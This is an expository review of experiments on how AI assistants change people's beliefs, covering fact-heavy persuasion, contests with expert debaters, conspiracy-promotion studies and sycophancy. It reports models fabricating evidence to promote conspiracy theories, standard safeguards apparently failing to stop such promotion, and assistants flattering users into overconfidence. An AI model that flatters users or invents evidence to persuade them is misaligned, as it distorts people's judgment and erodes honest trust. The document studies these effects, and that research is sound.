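| Ada | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cleo | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Dev | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Eva | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 |

The average climbs by exactly 8 points after every message, but nobody's belief ever rises by 8 points. If everyone who jumps does so by the same amount *J*, the average after message *t* is

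*b*₀ + *J* × *F*(*t*),

where *b*₀ is the starting belief and *F*(*t*) is the share of people who have jumped by then. A smooth average therefore shows only that people jumped at different times.

Under Moore and colleagues' results, average belief would jump after the first message and then decline, rather than climb smoothly. Suppose that half the participants don't change their belief, and that the other half have shifted by a total of 60, 50, 45 and 44 points after the first, second, third and fourth messages. Only the 44 is close to a reported figure. The average shift across all participants would then be 30, 25, 22.5 and 22 points. This doesn't contradict the Blitzcrank study, because people can rate each new argument higher than the last while gradually becoming less convinced of the conclusion.

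Researchers could test whether each person's belief rises gradually or in one jump by dividing their largest single rise by their net rise over the conversation. Someone whose belief rises evenly over four messages scores 0.25, and someone whose belief jumps once and stays there scores 1. Someone whose belief jumps by 60 points but ends up 44 points above where it started scores about 1.4. Moore and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could calculate these scores for the 40 people whose belief moved.

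## What in an assistant's messages persuades people

Moore and colleagues could see when people changed their minds, but a sudden shift in opinion after the first message does not show what in that message caused it. The cause could be the facts, the length or a confident tone, or the reader may not have bothered to argue.

Researchers can study a feature of an assistant's messages, such as how many facts they contain, by varying it at random and seeing whether beliefs change more. They can also measure the feature in each conversation and check whether it correlates with belief change, which is easier but can mislead. Curious people ask more questions, so they receive more facts, and they may also be more willing to change their minds. The number of facts would then correlate with persuasion even if the facts had no effect. Assigning people at random to a fact-heavy assistant rules out this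 explanation.

### The quantity of information

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions, and the researchers randomly gave it one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's own moral values, or to supply facts and evidence.

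The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The next-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 points, and the instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the plain one. Because instructions were assigned at random, we can be confident that the instruction to supply facts caused the extra increase of about 2.3 points. But the plain instruction alone produced almost four fifths of the effect.

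The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims. Telling a model to supply evidence may also change how relevant or well organised its messages are.

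Another result from the same study suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move the participant. They then had the assistant draft at least 12 replies each time and send the most promising. With two openly available models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, but it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for

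1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

or about 15% of the gain. Unless claims were worth far more in those conversations than elsewhere, most of the gain must have come from which claims the assistant made and how it put them.

The amount of information may also explain part of why conversations persuade more than static messages. Participants who read a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and those who talked with it moved by 2.9 points more. But the conversations averaged seven rounds, so they would usually have contained far more text than the message. We can't tell whether the difference came from the chance to reply or from the extra information. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

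### Contests with expert humans

If quantity matters, an assistant should have an advantage over any human who has to type. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other human persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

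| Persuader | Effect relative to the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one study, while the leads in the other rows come from pooled data, so the rows do not all add up to the same total for the AI.

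Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

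The researchers also handicapped the AI. Left alone, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. The handicapped version waited about 92 seconds and wrote about as much as a debater. Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target every day:

new target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*),

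where *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the data already collected. If they want 51 words and the first quarter of the data averages 63, the new target is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75 = 47 words.

Handicapping the AI by making its messages both shorter and slower removed its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow version, so the handicap caused the AI's loss of about 4 points. Either change could be responsible, because shorter messages carry less information and slower ones give people more time to think of objections.

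Hackenburg and colleagues favour lost information as the explanation. The handicap cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a close fit, but it is a correlation based on only 13 averages.

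The coached debaters fit this explanation less well. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a gain of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The slow AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 4.6 claims to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37, yet the first made no difference to persuasion and the second was associated with a gain of about 4 points. The debaters may have chosen their claims better. In the researchers' own analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI at the same number of claims, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

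It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim could add a little, or a long list could make the case look strong. More claims could also give the assistant a better chance of including the one argument that a particular person responds to. Ruth, in the swimming-pool example, needed only the argument about the litres, and nine more about boats would not have helped persuade her.

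The AI also persuaded people to donate more money than human canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. It is therefore hard to tell which technique persuaded them, because people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

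### Whether the claims have to be true

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated fact-checker whose scores agreed well with those of professionals rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. But instructing the most persuasive models to supply facts made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

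The researchers also tested whether inaccurate claims helped to persuade people or were just a by-product of making so many claims. They told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test of the effect of heavy lying, because the share of the model's claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is somewhat better evidence that inaccuracy itself didn't persuade people: conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

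People also seem bad at noticing inaccuracies. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues directly compared arguments for truth and falsehood. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an assistant that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Because everyone started out unsure, the researchers did not have to compare committed believers with committed sceptics.

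The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points after the assistant promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 after it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The standard safeguards apparently had no effect, because the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. On average, then, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but large changes in belief were more common when it did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the assistant argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

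Participants also liked the misleading assistant, which promoted the theory, better than the one that argued against it. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other assistant's, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting the theory and by 0.37 after conversations debunking it. The researchers suggest that people found the promoting assistant more agreeable because they had picked theories they already half believed.

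The difference in trust is small, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment. The paper is also inconsistent about its direction. According to a sentence on the pooled data from all four experiments, the assistants that argued against the theories were rated higher and trusted more, but according to the abstract and the discussion, they were rated lower and trusted less. The labels may be swapped in one of these places. Until Costello and colleagues clear this up, it would be unwise to rely on the finding that people trust misleading assistants more.

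#### Telling the assistant to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but now raised belief by only 4.6 points when it promoted one. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

This is strong evidence that accurate arguments worked better against the theories than for them, because the computer assigned the two sides at random. The evidence that the instruction weakened promotion is slightly less direct, because it compares people in the third experiment with people recruited separately for the second. Still, the two groups would have to differ a lot to explain a drop from 11.9 to 4.6.

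Part of the drop came from conversations in which the assistant did not promote the theory at all. This happened in 14.8% of cases, often because the assistant started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in those cases fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average rise in the remaining conversations, then

0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

so *x* is about 7.8. A fall from 11.9 to 7.8 is slightly more than half of the whole drop. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the assistant's failure to comply, but on these figures the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. They may have mattered even more, since the theories that the assistant still agreed to promote were probably those with more true evidence to cite.

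A rise of 7.8 points is still considerable for an assistant that mostly told the truth. It could palter, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even in the first two experiments, promotion raised belief by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told these models to promote a theory.

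| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims persuaded people most. Three models are too few to show that lying makes a model less persuasive, and they differ in many other ways, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that lies are especially persuasive.

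Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the assistant argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 24 points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims also undid the new beliefs, at least immediately, leaving people's belief about 6 points lower than when they started.

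### Longer explanations and stated certainty

If a large quantity of information persuades partly by looking like a strong case, a longer explanation should raise people's confidence even when it gives them no better reason to agree. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in an experiment with older models such as GPT-3.5, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence, although the answers were no more accurate and participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

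*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap among 28 people who predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Practice could explain some of the rise in confidence, because the phase with explanations came later. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages or model explanations. Their confidence averaged more than 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgements were wrong.

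*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found no such effect. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Their confidence did depend on the AI system's certainty, averaging about 5.9 when it was high and 5.6 when it was low. The results may differ partly because these participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, while Steyvers and colleagues asked about the model's answer. A long explanation can make someone believe an answer more without making them surer of their decision.

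Confident wording can raise people's confidence, but it does not seem to explain why AI is more persuasive than humans. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer words that express conviction, such as "absolutely" or "definitely", than humans did, and also fewer hedges. Adjusting for both differences did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage.

### How much people argue back

The same argument will persuade some people and not others, partly because some think of objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. Some were told that the partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant, but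 a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that it cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with it. They may have been too pessimistic, since GPT-4o shifted its position more than its human opponents did in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied. But MIT Sloan reports on a study in which a model defended its answer harder the more consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged it.

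The researchers varied the label, so the experiments support the claim that it makes people argue less and change their minds more. They give weaker support to the claim that people changed their minds *because* they argued less. The researchers didn't vary how much participants argued, and someone who finds a message convincing will have fewer objections to it. Researchers could test this by requiring some participants to write one objection to every message. If arguing less is the cause, the label should make little difference to how much those participants change their minds.

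Other experiments have not found that people are more persuaded by a partner they believe to be an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers randomly told 955 people that their partner was either an AI tool or a human expert, and belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the source was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI.

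Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of human partner. The human in Tomaino's experiments was supposedly another participant. A human expert has some authority, which could make up for any extra arguing. The label may also matter more for questions of taste, where anyone can think of an objection, than for conspiracy theories, where the assistant knows far more of the details than most people.

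People's opinion of AI also affects how persuasive it is. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing views when told the views come from AI, because they consider it better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An assistant could lose this advantage if people came to see it as partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics over three rounds and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

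Across the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the assistant argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, also found that people whose opinions moved more tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign participants' levels of trust or personality traits.

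In the contests with expert humans, slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made it seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. If people argue back more when they think their partner is human, this may have made the AI less persuasive, beyond any effect of including less information.

### Tone and authority

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates more than traditional video adverts typically do. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ.

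Random assignment shows that the conversations persuaded people, but not that their politeness helped, because the facts in them may have been persuasive on their own.

UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison between GPT-4 and human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with people more often, used more pleasantries and chose longer words. It also wrote four times as many sentences and gave practical help, such as recommending particular vegan brands. Any of these differences could have made GPT-4 more persuasive, so the comparison doesn't show which ones did.

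Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score each message from GPT-5 between 0 and 2 for logic, emotion and appeals to authority, such as citing a doctor. In a group of 32 people, those who received more appeals to authority changed their beliefs less. An increase of one standard deviation in these appeals was associated with about 10 points less belief change (*p* = 0.048). The researchers also found a negative relationship between appeals to authority and belief change in 750 earlier debates (*p* = 0.031). They found no significant relationship for logic or emotion in either dataset.

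The evidence is too weak to conclude that appeals to authority backfire. With three styles to test, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, and neither p-value meets it, although the agreement between the two datasets gives the finding some support. In the smaller group, the estimate for logic was almost as negative as the one for authority (−0.091 against −0.097), so those data barely distinguish the two. The results for emotion are mixed too. In an analysis of how beliefs changed from message to message, people who received more emotional messages were more likely to be in the group whose beliefs changed a lot.

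Participants' resistance could also have caused the appeals to authority, rather than the reverse. GPT-5 wrote each message after reading the participant's last reply, and it may have started citing doctors and studies only when someone was already resisting. Stubborn people would then see the most appeals to authority and change their minds least, even if the appeals did not make the messages less persuasive. Researchers could rule this out by randomly choosing the conversations in which the assistant is told to cite authorities and telling it to avoid them in the rest, while keeping the number of claims the same.

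## How agreement raises a user's confidence

An assistant can also make people more confident by agreeing with them. Suppose Ruth had typed that the water level rises, and the assistant had praised her reasoning. She would have kept her wrong answer, and her confidence in it might have risen from 40 to 60. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users whether or not they merit it. An assigned persuader, like those Jones and colleagues studied, may flatter people to get them to accept its answer, but a sycophantic assistant has no answer of its own to promote.

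### Personal disputes

In a 2026 University of Michigan experiment, 482 American adults considered interpersonal dilemmas, and an assistant agreed or disagreed with them. Agreement raised participants' confidence. Disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence, but it made them think less of the assistant.

A statistically significant result for agreement and a non-significant one for disagreement don't establish that agreement has the stronger effect. Suppose agreement raises confidence by 6 points in one group and disagreement lowers it by 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first change is statistically significant. But the two changes differ in size by only 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the difference could easily be chance.

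Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, which PsyPost describes in *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. In two experiments, participants read about a dispute in which they were supposedly in the wrong, and then an AI reply that either flattered or challenged them. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their past for eight rounds with an assistant that either flattered them or pushed back.

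People who talked with the flattering assistant were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour, according to the American radio station WRVO (2026). A regression table in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows that sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by 1.08 rating points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53. Sycophancy also raised their stated likelihood of returning to the assistant by 0.51 points and their trust in it by about 0.3.

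If the rating of rightness ran from 1 to 7, a difference of 1.08 equals 18 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a large effect for a short conversation. But the comparison group talked with an assistant that pushed back, so the figure combines any rise caused by flattery with any fall caused by pushback. Researchers would need a third group, with a neutral conversation, to separate the two.

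*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) notes that the researchers suggest the sycophantic replies had this effect partly because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The effect on people's sense of being right was also larger among those who viewed AI more favourably. That fits the idea that people treat the assistant's approval as evidence, but the researchers did not assign these attitudes, so other differences between people could explain the result.

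The Korean essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed one of their own relationship problems with a chatbot. People liked a validating chatbot more than a challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies and felt that they had learned more, though they may not have. An ordinary chatbot without special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

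Not every experiment has found that agreement makes people more confident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, participants' confidence rose by 0.382 on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between the assistant's personas (*p* = 0.298). Participants did rate the objective persona lower on respect. Getting help with a task may make people more confident whether or not the assistant flatters them.

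### Political opinions

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and included the kind of control group that Cheng and colleagues' comparison lacks. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The chatbot validated the first group's views, questioned the second group's views, and had no special instructions for the third group. The control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

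The researchers measured certainty and attitude extremity, which is how far someone's view lies from the middle of the scale. A gun control supporter who moves from 80 to 84 becomes more extreme, and so does an opponent who moves from 20 to 16. Iyer reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group.

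The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. In Hall and Hart's experiment, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot behaved much like a validating one. The two studies covered different topics and may have used different models, and either could explain the different results. A model that gives both sides of the gun control debate may still side with a user who describes a quarrel, because it has only the user's account.

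The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether one-sided facts or validation caused the change. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, and the rest only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. When they didn't, the difference was not significant. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

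This matches the finding that information accounts for much of an assistant's persuasiveness, except that here the information supports what the user already thinks. The result without facts is less certain because, if the five groups were equal in size, each had only about 240 people, a small sample for detecting a difference of a few points. Validation may also matter more in a personal dispute, where people often want an outsider's opinion and the assistant has few independent facts to offer.

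### Three agreeing replies

Agreement can mislead people who are neither vain nor careless. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) both model a user who reasons correctly from the false assumption that the assistant's replies are unbiased evidence.

Such a user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

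new odds = old odds × P(assistant agrees | claim true) / P(assistant agrees | claim false).

Suppose Mara is 60% sure she was right to miss her sister's birthday dinner, so her odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She assumes the assistant is impartial and would agree with her 80% of the time if she was right and 40% of the time if she was wrong. Each time it agrees, she therefore multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2. But this assistant agrees with everyone, so the correct multiplier is 1/1 = 1, and its replies give her no evidence about whether she was right.

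| Agreeing replies | Mara's odds | Her belief | Belief if she suspects the assistant | Belief if she knows it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 66% | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 86% | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% | 68% | 60% |

After three replies Mara is 92% sure, but she has learned nothing about whether she was right. Her mistakes are assuming that the assistant is impartial and counting each reply as separate evidence. If an impartial assistant gave its opinion and then repeated it twice, only the first reply should count, and she should stop at 75%.

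In the fourth column, Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant agrees with everyone. After *n* agreeing replies, her odds are

1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ).

Her belief peaks at 68% after the third reply, then falls to 62% by the tenth. An impartial assistant would probably have disagreed with her by then, so the long run of agreement is better evidence about the assistant than about the dinner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* also considers an "informed" user, who has to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is while judging whether the claim is true.

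That paper's model lets the user's opinion vary from round to round. The user voices an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, and the sycophantic chatbot validates whatever she has just said. With Mara's numbers, she has a 60% chance of claiming in the first round that she was right. If she does, the chance rises to 75% in the second round, and then to 86% in the third. The probability that she makes the claim all three times is

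0.6 × 0.75 × 0.86 ≈ 0.39.

If the assistant's replies had no effect on Mara, the chance that she would claim in all three rounds that she was right to miss the dinner would be only 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Each agreement makes her more likely to repeat the claim, which gives the assistant another chance to agree with it. The paper calls it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user reaches some high level of confidence in a false claim within a set number of rounds. If Mara was wrong to miss the dinner and the threshold is 90%, she has a 39% chance of reaching it in three rounds.

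The same arithmetic works when the assistant says only true things. Suppose there are ten equally weighty facts about gun control, five on each side, and a supporter hears three of the five that favour it. If she thinks the assistant picked them at random, and each would double her odds, she also multiplies her odds by eight. All ten facts together would have left her odds unchanged. This version fits Rathje and colleagues' third experiment better, because the chatbots made attitudes more extreme only when they gave facts.

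An assistant that agrees with everyone is an extreme case. Iyer describes tests on mathematics and medicine in which three models behaved sycophantically in 58% of interactions, including some where the user was right. Suppose the assistant would agree with Mara 90% of the time if she was right and 75% of the time if she was wrong. Its agreement would then be weak evidence that she was right, and three independent replies agreeing with her should raise her confidence from 60% to 72%. At 92%, she would still be 20 points too confident.

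Neither model shows that people reason this way. A rise in confidence after flattery could equally come from a good mood. It is also hard to say how confident someone should be about a quarrel, so researchers need tasks with a known answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people try to discover a rule and receive feedback that tends either to confirm or to disconfirm their guesses. The researchers predicted that confirming feedback would raise confidence more, even among people who never found the rule, whose extra confidence would be unwarranted.

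### Whether users allow for the bias

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

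Yet Rathje and colleagues' participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. These findings are compatible because the questions differ. Mara might notice that an assistant is gushing and still think its verdict is fair, particularly if she already thinks she was right. To correct for the bias, she would have to give its agreement less weight, and noticing its manner doesn't guarantee that she will. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a result of this kind. People's behaviour may therefore be closer to the table's third column than to its fourth, even when they have reason to be suspicious.

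### When disagreement changes minds

The Michigan result seems to conflict with the many experiments in which an assistant argued against people and changed their beliefs. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the assistant always argued against the participant's initial leaning, and the average belief moved by about 23 points.

Logic alone would make disagreement the more powerful of the two for Mara. If she takes the assistant to be impartial, it should disagree with her 20% of the time if she was right and 60% if she was wrong, so one disagreeing reply would divide her odds by three and take her from 60% to 33%. That is a fall of 27 points, compared with a rise of 15 after agreement. She expects agreement 64% of the time, and Bayes' rule requires the expected gains and losses to balance:

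0.64 × 15 ≈ 0.36 × 26.7 ≈ 9.6.

If people in the Michigan experiment did respond more to agreement than to disagreement, they were not updating like Mara. They had a lower opinion of the assistant that disagreed, so they may have decided that it was a poor judge. Or they may have kept their view for other reasons and disliked the assistant for opposing it.

The amount of evidence probably explains much of the conflict. An assistant that merely disagrees gives the user a second opinion, which is easy to dismiss. The assistants that changed people's minds most usually supplied dozens of facts. Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed* contrasts the success of AI that presents enough counterevidence with a 2023 review of 25 studies, which found that most existing methods of changing conspiracy beliefs don't work. The chatbot's instructions matter too. Rathje and colleagues told their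 disagreeable chatbot to question people's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to persuade.

An assistant can offer more evidence on some topics than on others. It may have far more information than a believer does about the collapse of a building, but its only information about Mara's sister is what Mara types. Mara can reasonably think she is the better judge, and nobody can show her a document that settles the matter. Tech Policy Press describes conversations with GPT-4o that lowered people's certainty, with some exceptions, but those people held false or unsupported beliefs, which facts could contradict.

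The length of the exchange matters because an assistant that disagrees with a user can answer the user's objections only in a later reply, as it did when Ruth brought up the boat. Agreement provokes few objections, so one reply may be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that even a single interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility. To test this explanation, researchers could randomly assign people to receive one reply or eight from an assistant that agrees or disagrees, while keeping the total number of facts the same. The number of replies should make more difference when the assistant disagrees.

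Measures of extremity can also hide a change of mind. Someone who moves from 60 to 40 on gun control has switched sides, but both ratings are 10 points from the middle, so their extremity hasn't changed. Rathje and colleagues' figure of 2.28 points therefore can't be compared directly with the belief shifts other researchers report. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, avoid this problem by separating beliefs that grow stronger when the AI agrees from those that weaken or reverse when it disagrees.

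People's views of an assistant's bias also seem to depend on what it is compared with. Tormala and Lu's *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* compared AI with human sources of the same opposing message. Across four studies with 2,061 people, participants considered the AI less biased. Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot that disagreed with participants to one that agreed, and participants called the disagreeing chatbot highly biased. People may well trust an opposing AI more than an opposing human and still trust an agreeing AI most.

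When Rathje and colleagues let participants choose which models to talk with, the participants consistently chose the sycophantic ones. This preference matters more outside the laboratory, where nobody assigns people to an assistant that challenges them.

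## What changes when a conversation ends early or late

Outside the laboratory, people choose which assistant to talk to and when to stop. Three questions are easy to confuse here: how an extra round affects a user's belief, who ends the conversation, and how much of any change in belief lasts for weeks or months.

### Why comparing short and long conversations misleads

Comparing short conversations with long ones can make confidence seem to fall with each round even if no user's confidence fell. For example, 100 users might each start with a confidence of 0.5 in an assistant's argument. Forty of them gain 0.2 a round, reach 0.9 after two rounds and leave satisfied. The other 60 stay at 0.5 and continue for five rounds because they are still arguing. Average final confidence is then 0.9 in the two-round conversations and 0.5 in the five-round ones, and a straight line through those two averages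 falls by about 0.13 for every extra round.

| Round | Users in the round | Their average confidence after it | Average of all 100, using each user's latest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The average in the third column rises for two rounds, then drops in round three because the 40 most convinced users have left. Readers could mistake the drop for the assistant talking people out of what it had persuaded them to believe. Adjusting for users' starting confidence, a common remedy, would not remove the drop, since all 100 started at 0.5.

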